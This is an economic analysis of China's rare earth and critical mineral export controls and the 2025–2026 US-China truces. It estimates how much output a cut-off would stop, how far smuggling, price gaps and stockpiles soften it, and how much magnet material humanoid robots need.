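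According to the White House account in Fortune (2025), China paused its broad new controls in exchange for the United States rolling back its subsidiaries rule. The United States also dropped the threatened 100% tariff, extended its pause on some other tariffs and halved a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl. China promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and to resume buying American soybeans.

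Critics of the deal argue China gave up very little. The Australian university UTS (2025) calls it "brilliant diplomacy", because China won tariff relief for pausing a future threat while keeping the licences that were already disrupting supply. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, judges that the United States gained little and exposed its economic dependence on China. By contrast, The Economist's *America and China have only holstered their trade weapons* argues that the pause lasts because both governments still expect to gain more from tolerance than from confrontation.

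The critics are right that the exchange was uneven. The American subsidiaries rule had been in force for about six weeks when Washington suspended it, whereas most of China's October package had not yet taken effect. But China also failed to get Washington to lift its main controls on advanced chips, and it gave up, for at least a year, the power to regulate sales between two foreign companies. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The published Busan terms did not include this, so it is hard to say how much rare earths influenced the decision.

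The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, meant to stop a rival from acting, from compellence, meant to make it act or reverse something it has done. China's threats failed to prevent the subsidiaries rule but quickly forced its suspension. Neither government has persuaded the other to abandon a long-standing policy. So far, mineral leverage seems most useful for reversing recent measures, before companies and officials have adapted to them.

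Fear of retaliation does not always prevent a cut-off. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was in force for 11 months. It followed tighter American chip controls, so the United States had already used some of the restrictions that might have deterred China.

### Summits and extensions in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the White House said China had agreed to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and other rare earths. It did not repeat its late-2025 claim that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets the change as implicit acceptance of the licensing system. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also expected China to keep its licences, and found the mention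 of neodymium "curious" because the April controls had never covered it (S&P Global (2026)).

Summits in Beijing and in Washington in September produced boards to manage trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On 9 November, China extended its pause on the October package, and the Commerce Department's export control agency extended its pause on the subsidiaries rule to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). If either government lets its pause lapse, the other can do the same at once, which gives both a reason to renew.

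A week later, Washington tested the truce by issuing a rule that requires licences for data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, even from outside China. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

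China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but five days after the rule took effect it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. This is good evidence that both governments now separate some disputes from the truce. China's mineral leverage has also not stopped the United States from tightening chip controls. Beijing may, however, be saving its reply for the January talks. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Ganglani that the main issue was now the conditions for extending the truce beyond that date, and that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline.

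The truce has not restored normal trade, and China blacklisted two American rare earth companies in June 2026 while it was in force. A government can formally keep a truce and still apply pressure through individual licences, as long as no single refusal is serious enough to provoke retaliation.

### How the restraint could break down

Each country is using the truce to reduce its dependence on the other. Some American conservatives defend the truce as a way to gain time to fix weaknesses in supply chains, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. Chinese leaders are increasingly confident that they can end American control of advanced chips within several years, according to the Asia Society. It warns that the balance will erode if either country reduces its main vulnerabilities first.

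Leverage over chips might last longer than leverage over minerals and magnets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues that control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology is durable and tends to entrench itself. If new refineries elsewhere weaken China's position before Chinese companies can replace foreign chip tools, Beijing would have a growing reason to use its leverage while it still works. If Chinese companies replace those tools first, Washington would lose its best means of retaliation while American manufacturers still needed Chinese magnets. Restraint is safest when both countries become less dependent at a similar pace, but neither can easily tell how fast the other is moving.

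Mutual restraint also depends on both governments expecting to need each other for years. For example, the truce might be worth 10 units a year to China, while breaking it would bring a single gain of 50. If there is a 90% chance each year that the relationship will continue on the same terms, the expected value of future cooperation is:

10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90

China does better by keeping the truce. If the chance is only 50%, future cooperation is worth 10 and China does better by breaking the truce. A government that believed a decisive lead was near would act more as it would in the second case, because it would expect later retaliation to matter less. Even if the belief were wrong, it could end the truce. It could also tempt the country that is behind to break the truce, if a cut-off seemed to be its last chance to slow the leader.

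Mineral restrictions also take effect faster than chip restrictions. A factory without magnets may stop within weeks, but a Chinese AI company denied new chips can keep using those it has. In a short crisis, the United States would probably face more pressure to settle, especially close to an election. Over several years, new refineries would relieve the American shortage, while Chinese AI companies without foreign chips could fall further behind. Restricting ethane exports was a sensible American choice in 2025 because a cut-off hurts quickly, but China can replace ethane more easily than advanced chip tools by making plastics from other raw materials.

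## How much output a cut-off would stop

The three views of China's leverage differ first on how much production a cut-off would stop. Published estimates of the damage range from a few billion dollars to several trillion, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about replacing a missing input.

### Why a cheap input can matter a little or a lot

Economists often describe production with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution sets how well other inputs can stand in for a scarce one. If an industry loses part of one input and keeps all the others, its output becomes:

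Y/Y0 = [(1 − a) + a · x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y/Y0 is output after the cut-off divided by output before it. Here a is the input's share of total cost, x is the fraction of the usual supply that still arrives, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to x^a.

Rare earths' share of product cost, a, is tiny. The IEA estimates that they make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of a car's value, and that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of a car. That implies a cost share of about 0.05% for cars, so 0.1% is a reasonable round number for products that use magnets more heavily.

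Suppose a is 0.001 and half the usual supply arrives. If σ is 1, output falls by only 0.07%. If σ is 0.1, the exponent inside the bracket is −9, and 0.5 to the power of −9 is 512. The bracket comes to 0.999 + 0.512, or 1.511, and raising that to the power of −1/9 gives 0.955, so output falls by about 4.5%. As σ approaches zero, manufacturers have to combine their inputs in fixed proportions, so halving the supply of magnets cuts car output by 50%.

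| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if half the supply arrives | Output lost if a tenth arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 78% |
| Near 0 | 50% | 90% |

The depth of the cut matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2, an industry that keeps half its supply loses very little output, while one that keeps a tenth loses nearly half. The loss from a tight cut-off can therefore be more than a hundred times the loss from a leaky one.

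Prices give a rough check on which row applies. At an elasticity of 0.1, buyers who lost half their supply would bid the price up about 650-fold. In 2026, European prices for dysprosium and terbium were about five times Chinese prices. If losing half the supply raised prices by only that much, the elasticity would be about 0.4 and output would fall by about 0.1%. Yttrium, whose European price rose about 174-fold, looks much harder to replace. But these prices come only from companies that could still buy the metals.

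### Why substitution gets easier with time

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed that a common shortcut in economics, multiplying an input's share of the economy by the size of the shock, can badly misestimate the damage when the shock is large. Walmart and electricity producers each have sales worth about 4% of American GDP, so the shortcut predicts the same damage from an equal shock to either, even though shoppers can go to another store and factories cannot run without power. As a hard-to-replace input becomes scarcer, its price jumps and its share of spending grows, so each further loss reduces output by more than the last. Allowing for this raised their estimate of the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

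Several studies find elasticities of substitution between companies' inputs well below 1, and sometimes very close to zero, over periods as short as a business cycle. The elasticity rises later because more things can change. In the first weeks of a cut-off, a motor manufacturer is limited to its existing design, production line and approved suppliers. Within a year or two, it can redesign the motor and approve a new magnet. Over longer periods, workers and capital can move into making whatever is scarce.

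A simple case from Baqaee and Farhi shows how large an effect that last step can have. Suppose that consumers need two products in fixed proportions, and one of them suddenly becomes harder to make. If workers cannot change industries, the elasticity for the whole economy is zero. If they can move freely into the affected industry, it rises to 0.5, even though consumers are no more flexible than before. In the table above, an elasticity of zero means losing 50% of output, while 0.5 means losing 0.1%. A country without refineries cannot make this adjustment quickly, because it must build them before workers can move into them.

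Economists publicly debated the same question in 2022, when Germany faced the loss of Russian gas. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that a stop of Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5% to 3%, while many industrialists predicted collapse. In the pandemic year of 2020, GDP had fallen by 4.5%. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022) shows how the economists calculated the upper figure. Gas made up about 1.2% of national spending, and they assumed that Germany would lose 30% of its gas. They chose an elasticity of 0.1, lower than the average estimate of 0.18 for the first year after a change in gas prices. This gave a loss of 2.3%, which they rounded up to 3% to allow for effects missing from the model. The formula above gives a little under 3%.

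The economist François Geerolf objected that the method was "strongly biased towards finding small effects" (Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*). Russia did cut off the gas in the summer of 2022, and German GDP declined only mildly, although real wages fell more that year than in any other since records began in 1950. Three of the participants credit households and companies with adapting, and think the lesson applies to a future break with China (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*). Their critics had mostly reasoned from what a particular plant could do without gas. A chemical company might have had no substitute for gas in making ammonia, but it could buy ammonia from abroad.

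Manufacturers could adapt to a loss of magnets in some of the same ways. A car maker that cannot import magnets may be able to import whole motors with the magnets already inside, as several considered doing in 2025. Magnets also make up a smaller share of costs than gas does, which reduces the loss at any given elasticity. But Norwegian gas can directly replace Russian gas, whereas manufacturers make magnets to each customer's specification. Germany's shortfall was also less than a third of its gas, while a strict ban could remove almost all of a country's heavy rare earths.

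A magnet shortage under Chinese licences would cost more than an equally large shortage in an open market. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that gas was a major shock for the chemical company BASF but not for the economy as a whole, and added that such forecasts assume that price signals still work. High prices move a scarce input to the companies that lose most without it. Chinese licences can prevent this, because each buyer promises not to pass the magnets on without permission. A washing-machine maker with a licence could not legally sell its magnets to a car maker whose production line had stopped.

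### The magnet shortage of 2025

The shortage that followed China's April 2025 licensing rules is the best recent evidence. Chinese customs recorded exports of about 2,600 tonnes of rare earth magnets in April, down roughly half from a year earlier, and 1,200 tonnes in May, down roughly three-quarters. These totals include basic magnets that needed no licence. Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and 5,600 in July, close to the normal level, and passed 6,000 in August.

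Ford stopped its Chicago plant, which builds the Explorer, for about a week in May. Suzuki halted most production of its Swift car in Japan on 26 May and returned to full production in mid-June. In early June, CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, said that several production lines and plants in Europe had shut down. By its count, Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of licence applications that suppliers had filed since April. Even after shipments recovered, magnets from outside China sold at a significant premium, according to the IEA, because buyers had begun to pay for security of supply.

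The stoppages are hard to see in figures for total output. In the Federal Reserve's first estimates, American production of motor vehicles and parts rose by 4.9% in May, the worst month for Chinese magnet exports, and fell by 2.6% in June. Tariffs and model changeovers probably affected these figures more than magnets did. A plant that builds 250,000 cars a year loses about 5,000 if it stops for a week, which is 0.05% of the roughly 10 million vehicles American factories build in a year. The plant can also recover some of that loss by running extra shifts once parts arrive.

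From April to June, magnet exports were a little under half their level a year earlier, close to the half-supply case in the table. With an elasticity of zero and no stocks, production outside China of goods containing Chinese magnets would have fallen by about half. The elasticity was close to zero on a single assembly line, but production across the industry fell far less because companies ran down their stocks, some suppliers got licences early, and customers who could not get one model could buy another.

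The shortage lasted about three months, and car makers had reason to expect it to end. A company that expects supply to return will use its last magnets to keep the line running, but it would have to ration them if it expected a year without deliveries. The small loss of output is therefore a poor guide to how much would be lost nine months into a cut-off. The threat worked politically partly because governments were negotiating to keep open the plants that would have stopped next, which far outnumbered those that had already stopped.

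### From $6.5 trillion to $3.4 billion

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if China fully applied its 2025 rare earth controls, including the suspended October package. This is the largest published figure for the cost of a cut-off. The United States and Europe each account for more than $1.5 trillion, and the car industry worldwide for more than $3 trillion. A similar calculation for battery-grade graphite gives over $300 billion.

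The $6.5 trillion figure measures exposure by counting the full value of each finished product, so a $40,000 car with $150 worth of magnets adds $40,000 to the total. Manufacturers would lose all of it only if they received no controlled material for a full year, had no stocks, found no substitutes and built nothing else with the idle workers and machines (in the formula, x and σ would both be zero). The value of production is also larger than its contribution to GDP, because it includes steel, glass and other inputs, some of which suppliers could sell elsewhere.

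The IEA also calls the number a "potential economic cost", which can mislead readers. Car production alone shows why it is a poor forecast. If car output outside China had fallen in proportion to magnet exports from April to June 2025, car makers would have lost about $400 billion of production in those three months. They actually lost a week or a few weeks of production at scattered plants.

The lowest prominent figure comes from USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), which estimates that a one-year ban on all Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. A ban on gallium alone would reduce GDP by $3.1 billion, or 0.013%, and a ban on germanium alone would reduce it by $0.4 billion.

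The researchers began by working out how much metal would be left. China's net exports of gallium were 159 tonnes in 2022. Without them, buyers elsewhere would compete for what remained until the price had risen high enough to balance the market. From past data, the researchers estimated a price elasticity of demand of −0.53, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount that buyers want by about 0.53%. The new price comes out at about 2.6 times the old one, and the quantity that buyers take is:

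2.6^(−0.53) ≈ 0.60

A cut-off would leave the rest of the world with about 40% less gallium. The germanium shortfall would be only 5.5%, because producers and stocks outside China could replace most of the lost exports. Stocks alone could make up for a ban on up to 58% of China's germanium exports.

The next step spreads the shortage across some 400 American industries, using official tables of what each industry buys from the others. Only the part of an industry's output that uses gallium has to shrink. The model then finds the smallest change in production that keeps gallium use within the available supply, and adds up the lost GDP. Higher gallium prices cause only 6% of the loss, and lost production causes the rest. This supports one part of the chokehold argument, that a shortage does far more harm by stopping production than by raising prices.

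| | IEA | USGS |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Rare earths | Gallium and germanium |
| Result | $6.5 trillion a year | $3.4 billion in one year |
| Area | All countries outside China | United States |
| What it counts | Full value of exposed products | Fall in GDP |
| Supply lost | Everything the controls could block | About 40% of gallium, 5.5% of germanium |
| Adjustment | None | Stocks, spare capacity and response to prices |

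Some of the gap between the two figures comes from the different materials and countries, but most of it comes from the method. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer version of the USGS model to estimate how much US GDP would fall if imports of one mineral from one country stopped for a year. For imports from China, the loss is about $4.5 billion for samarium, $2.1 billion for lutetium, $1.8 billion for terbium, $1.6 billion for dysprosium and $0.4 billion for neodymium. The loss for neodymium is low because other countries now produce more of the light rare earths. The estimate for gallium falls to $1.4 billion, and the estimate for germanium rises to $0.8 billion.

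Nassar and colleagues warn that adding up such results does not give the effect of losing several minerals at once. They report losses for six of the April 2025 elements. As a rough guide to scale, these losses total about $11 billion, less than 1% of the American production that the IEA counts as exposed. The model can also produce large losses where there is little room for adjustment. For rhodium from South Africa, used mainly in catalytic converters, the loss is $64 billion, far more than for any Chinese material.

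The USGS figures are probably too low for a strict and lasting cut-off. The 2024 study covers the metals, compounds and wafers that American factories buy, but leaves out finished devices made abroad with Chinese gallium, so it would not count the losses of an American phone company that could not get radio chips from Taiwan. The method also assumes that scarce supplies go to the buyers who will pay most, and it treats the different forms of a metal as interchangeable, although a company that needs high-purity crystals cannot use an oxide. An average over a whole industry can also easily miss a shortage of one essential part. For the magnet elements, Nassar and colleagues identify makers of audio and video equipment as large losers, whereas the 2025 shortage showed up first in car plants.

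The substitution formula can reproduce losses of both sizes. With $1.5 trillion of American production exposed, a cost share of 0.1% and an elasticity of 0.2, the loss is about $6 billion if half the supply arrives and nearly $680 billion if a tenth arrives. A government planning for a cut-off needs to know which case it faces, and it can't learn that from either headline figure. The evidence from 2025 suggests that a disruption of a few months would cause the smaller loss. A ban that lasted a year and stopped finished magnets as well as raw materials could cause a loss in the hundreds of billions, but only if little supply got through and adjustment was very slow.

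### Dependence and export strength over a decade

A country can also lose by failing to build new industries, and none of these estimates covers that loss. Klimek, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries*, looked for this effect in world trade data from 2007 to 2023. Starting from three customs codes for rare earth metals and compounds, they used a language model to suggest which products use them, which products use those in turn, and so on. They kept a link between an input and a product only if it recurred across repeated prompts and countries that imported the input also tended to export the product. The resulting network has 168 product groups, from oxides through magnets and ceramics to electronics and machinery.

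For each country and product, they calculated three measures of dependence:

- **Exposure** is imports divided by the sum of imports and exports.
- **Concentration** is high when most imports come from a few suppliers.
- **Systemic trade risk** adds up the political instability of a country's suppliers, of their suppliers, and so on along the chain.

They then tested whether dependence in 2008–2011 predicted how a country's export strength had changed by 2020–2023. They measured this strength as the country's share of world exports of a product divided by its share of all world exports. Countries with high exposure tended to gain strength, which suggests that some replaced imports with their own production. Countries whose inputs, such as magnets, carried high systemic risk tended to gain less. Gains tended to be larger where the supply of inputs was highly concentrated, perhaps because this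 prompted governments to support local producers.

These findings partly support both sides of the argument. The gains in exposed countries fit the evidence from patents and exports after 2010 that dependence on China encouraged companies to adapt. The weaker growth where inputs were risky fits the claim that a country without a secure supply of magnets will struggle to build the industries that use them. It also suggests that securing ore alone would do little for those industries.

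The study shows correlations, and a country with risky suppliers may have lagged for other reasons, such as poor infrastructure or a small home market. Customs codes are also broad, and a language model can produce links that do not exist in actual production. Above all, the measure of systemic risk is based on political unrest, so a perfectly stable supplier adds nothing to it, even if its government is willing to stop exports. China's stability score changed little over the period, although its government changed its policy on rare earth exports more than once.

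## How far leakage and stockpiles soften a cut-off

How much production a cut-off stops depends heavily on how much of the material still gets through. In the substitution formula, an industry with a cost share of 0.1% and an elasticity of 0.2 loses 45% of its output when a tenth of its usual supply arrives. If smugglers and middlemen raise that to a quarter, the loss falls to about 5.5%. A ban therefore has to block nearly all supply to do great harm to an industry that can substitute even a little. Buyers can also delay the harm by drawing on stockpiles.

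### Ways round a ban

The simplest way around a cut-off is to ship through a third country. For example, a Chinese exporter sells to a company in Thailand, which resells to an American customer. American law allows the purchase, so the legal risk falls on the Chinese seller and the middleman.

Sellers can also disguise the goods. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, described the method in Reuters' *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025). Agents in China bought gallium from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker obtained about 200 kg a month this way. Each month's supply takes up only 34 litres, but a year's supply is 12% of the roughly 20 tonnes that American factories use a year. Parker wanted 500 kg a month but feared that larger shipments would attract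 attention. The Rare Earth Observer, an industry newsletter, describes a similar trade in dysprosium and terbium, which smugglers mix into soldering materials, declare as ferroalloys and send to India for resale to Western buyers.

Buyers can legally avoid the controls by buying a product from further along the supply chain. China's April 2025 list covers magnets but not the products that contain them, so a car maker without a licence can order complete motors from China, or send half-finished motors there for a Chinese plant to fit the magnets. Some yttrium products are also exempt, including certain powders for spraying protective coatings, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha. Large amounts of a mineral can enter a country inside other goods. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* estimates that the United States consumes about 20 tonnes of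 gallium a year, or as much as 200 if the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs is counted.

Buying finished goods keeps assembly lines running but moves business to China. If a one-kilogram magnet contains 3% dysprosium, that dysprosium costs a Chinese manufacturer about $7 and a European manufacturer buying on the open market about $146, at the November 2026 prices in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Magnet makers outside China lose orders at such prices. Their former customers then depend on China for motors, which the Chinese government could also add to its control list.

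### Trade after the December 2024 ban

Antimony leaked the most visibly after China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Reuters found in customs records that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico from December 2024 to April 2025, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Both had become top-three markets for Chinese antimony. A Thai subsidiary of one Chinese producer shipped at least 3,366 tonnes to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The shipping records do not prove where the metal came from, but the simplest explanation is that Chinese antimony was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

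Chinese and American records of the gallium trade disagree. Chinese customs had recorded no exports of gallium or germanium to the United States since the licensing rules of August 2023, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*. By these records, the trade had ended before the ban. But American customs recorded Chinese gallium arriving until March 2025. Indirect shipment could explain part of the difference, because import records usually give a product's country of origin, while export records give the last destination known when it left.

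American imports of gallium metal rose sharply in 2025, even though China's share of them fell from about 38% in 2022 to below 5%. Hart and Funaiole, in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, trace most of the other imports to Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recycle gallium from chip-making scrap. China's gallium exports to all countries fell 94% in 2025. The United States thus seems to have drawn mainly on metal already outside China, plus an unknown amount of smuggled metal that no customs office recorded as gallium. This supply cannot last indefinitely, because the scrap comes from factories that use Chinese gallium.

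There is less evidence of smuggling for germanium. In mid-2025, American imports of all three metals were on course to match or exceed pre-ban levels, at higher prices, while China's total germanium exports remained below pre-control levels. Germanium has more producers outside China, so the American imports did not necessarily involve smuggling.

Japan's yttrium trade in 2026 gives a rough estimate of how much lost Chinese supply indirect supply can replace. 王 reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes to 18 in the first nine months. Japan's imports from all countries fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that imports from other countries, including South Korea and the United States, roughly tripled, from about 90 tonnes to 276. The increase replaced only about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply. Much of it may have been old stock, as the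 head of the mining company Aclara thinks that most yttrium now trading outside China left before the controls.

### How China tries to close the gaps

China relies on the end-user promises in its licences and on the December 2024 notice's threat to foreign companies that resell to Americans. A Japanese or German gallium refiner that resells to them risks losing its only large source of raw metal, and American customers are rarely worth that risk, as CSIS points out.

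In May 2025 more than ten ministries, including the Ministry of State Security, and dozens of local officials began a joint campaign against smuggling and transshipment. Offenders face fines, export bans and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. Authorities can also prosecute sellers that fail to check who the final user is. Magnet makers must now report their sales volumes and customers' names through an online tracking system, which gives officials a record to compare with the end-user declarations.

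These rules also discourage lawful trade. Some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship yttrium even with a licence because they fear the buyer will resell it to a restricted user, according to 王. In January 2026 a trade analyst told S&P Global that China's exports were going to fewer countries than before the April 2025 controls. Officials or exporters may have been avoiding likely middlemen, but slow licensing may also explain the change.

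Suspending the ban on exports to the United States did not restore the trade. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had received no permits to export them to American customers. Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons for the delays: a backlog of applications, concern about military use, a wish to favour Chinese chip makers, and a wish to keep bargaining power.

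Large companies have the most trouble evading the controls, because they need more material than small mislabelled shipments can supply and auditors check where it comes from. Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reports that one big American company with defence and civilian businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month for lack of an export licence, and that the White House had to intervene with Beijing.

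### Prices as a test of leakage

If leakage were easy, traders would buy in China and sell abroad until the two prices differed only by freight and taxes. The gap beyond that is therefore a rough measure of the cost and risk of getting one more kilogram out of China.

The IEA reported in July 2026 that European prices were around five times Chinese ones for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium. The gaps for which there are newer figures have widened. The table adds Bloomberg's figures, as relayed by 王, and those of the investment firm Sprott, as reported in *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?*

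| Price outside China as a multiple of the Chinese price | IEA, July 2026 | Bloomberg, early November 2026 | Sprott, 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium | almost 3 | – | – |
| Gallium | about 5 | 12 | – |
| Terbium | about 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Dysprosium | about 5 | 20 | 22 |
| Yttrium | – | 125 | about 185 |

Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Ex-China rare earths premium to grow, especially for heavies* put the gap between dysprosium prices outside and inside China at 4.4 times in 2025 and expected it to reach 8.3 times by 2027. By November 2026 the gap was already more than double the 2027 forecast. It had grown this wide even though smugglers had had 19 months to organise since the April 2025 controls and a growing reward for evading them, which is good evidence that leakage cannot meet demand for heavy rare earths or gallium.

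Prices outside China can be far above Chinese prices even when leakage is large, because the material that escapes may still leave buyers short. The ratio between the two prices also rises when Chinese prices fall, as gallium prices did in 2025, when blocked exports and weaker demand from solar manufacturers left a surplus in China. Most manufacturers do not pay the price quoted outside China, since those with licences or long contracts may pay much less. The quotes best reflect what buyers without them have to pay.

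Adamas Intelligence's *The fallacy of European rare earth prices* argues that the quotes are unreliable because they come from middlemen and rest on negligible trade. Adamas sells competing price assessments, and Sprott runs a fund that invests in rare earth companies outside China, so each has a commercial interest in its own position. In *What the rare earth cost curve can tell us*, however, Adamas accepts that warehouse prices reflect real short-term scarcity but thinks they are a poor guide to prices once new plants open.

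Customs records help settle the question because they cover actual purchases. In September 2026 the average price Japan paid for imported yttrium oxide was 64 times what it had been a year earlier. Reuters found in Chinese data that, in the year or so after April 2025, Japan received just 4% as much dysprosium from China as in the previous 12 months, and Germany received none. China's exports of controlled rare earth compounds and metals to the United States averaged 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, down 75% from before the controls.

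The shortage of finished magnets is much milder. In May 2026, buyers were paying 1.5 to 3 times the earlier price for them, while dysprosium and terbium outside China cost four to five times as much as before the controls. China's total rare earth exports had almost recovered by then, but its exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still down by about half. The cut-off therefore restricts the heavy elements that foreign magnet makers need more than it restricts the finished magnets that compete with theirs.

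### Stockpiles and months of cover

How long a stockpile lasts depends on the shortfall it has to fill:

months of cover = stock / (monthly use − monthly supply still arriving)

Suppose a country normally uses 100 tonnes of dysprosium a month and holds 200 tonnes.

| Share of normal supply still arriving | Cover if use stays the same | Cover if users save 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 2.9 months |
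| A tenth | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Half | 4 months | 10 months |
| 70% | 6.7 months | No limit |

A two-month reserve can last most of a year if some supply still leaks through and users cut consumption. The same reserve would soon run out in a complete cut-off, and replacing three years of supply would take 3,600 tonnes.

Japan has shown that stocks can keep an industry running for some time. By September 2026 it had imported nearly 700 tonnes less yttrium than the year before, a shortfall equal to about six months of normal imports. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes protective coatings for chip equipment, no longer had enough material to supply Chinese customers. Yet in November the chip maker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI still reported no effect on their production. Japan keeps the size of its state metal reserves secret, and in October its industry minister denied reports that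 yttrium could run out within months. The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the denial, but it also prevents Beijing from calculating how long a cut-off would have to last.

In February 2026, the United States announced Project Vault, a reserve for civilian manufacturers. The older National Defense Stockpile serves the arms industry. Project Vault combines about $2 billion of private money with a loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal lender. EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* describes an independently governed partnership between manufacturers and investors that will store raw materials across the country. The reserve will include all 60 minerals on the official American list, according to CSIS's *Project Vault*. It aims to hold about 60 days of supply, according to Bloomberg's sources in 3DTested's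 *Trump administration plans $12bn critical minerals stockpile to offset China supply risk*.

Early doubts about Project Vault were over whether the bank would get its money back and whether enough companies would take part (E&E News, *Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape*). In April an official said the project was close to completing its first round of funding (Reuters, *US Project Vault aims to close first funding tranche soon, official says*, 2026).

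Stockpiles of the metals with the smallest markets are cheap but can be hard to fill. Sixty days of American gallium consumption, at 20 tonnes a year, is about 3.3 tonnes, which would cost only $6 million even at the record price of $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026. But Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage push prices up further and take metal from the factories the reserve is meant to protect. Chinese licences are also difficult for a reserve to obtain, because it cannot name a final user or use when it buys. The best time to fill a reserve is therefore before a dispute or when tensions ease.

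The IEA estimates the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier. Annual costs are much lower than the value of the stock because the owner mainly pays for financing and storage and can sell the material later. The stockpiles would pay for themselves if they prevented $9 billion of losses once a decade.

A reserve of oxide or metal is useful only to countries that can turn it into parts. Dysprosium in an American warehouse would not have ended Ford's 2025 stoppage, which CSIS cites as a reason for Project Vault, unless someone could quickly have made it into magnets of the right shape and grade. Car makers can hold magnets themselves at little cost. For a plant that builds 250,000 cars a year with $150 of magnets in each, three months of stock costs about $9.4 million to buy and, at 8% a year for finance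 and storage, about $750,000 a year to hold. A one-week stoppage at the same plant delays about $200 million of sales if each car costs $40,000. The manufacturer's main risk is that a new motor design leaves it with magnets that no longer fit.

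## Robots: how many magnets they need and what could replace them

An electric car contains about 1.4 kg of NdFeB magnets on average, so a car maker can stockpile them cheaply. A humanoid robot contains 2 to 4.5 kg. The market for humanoids is still tiny, but in an industrial explosion, a shortage of robot motors would slow growth.

### Why robot joints use strong magnets

A robot moves each joint with an actuator, which combines an electric motor, a gearbox, sensors and control electronics. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

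In the motor, current in copper windings pushes against the field of permanent magnets. A stronger magnet gives more torque, or turning force, from the same current. To produce the same torque, a motor with weaker magnets has to be larger or carry more current. The heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so 20% more current means 44% more heat. A car can carry a few extra kilograms of motor and cool it with liquid, but a robot has to lift its own motors. The shoulder motor, for example, has to lift the elbow motor.

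A gearbox lets a small motor do the work of a larger one:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × gear efficiency

Suppose a robot's knee needs 100 newton metres of torque. With a 100:1 gearbox that is 80% efficient, the motor has to supply 1.25 newton metres. With a 10:1 gearbox that is 90% efficient, the motor has to supply about 11 newton metres, so it must be several times larger and needs far more magnet material.

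### How much rare earth goes into one robot

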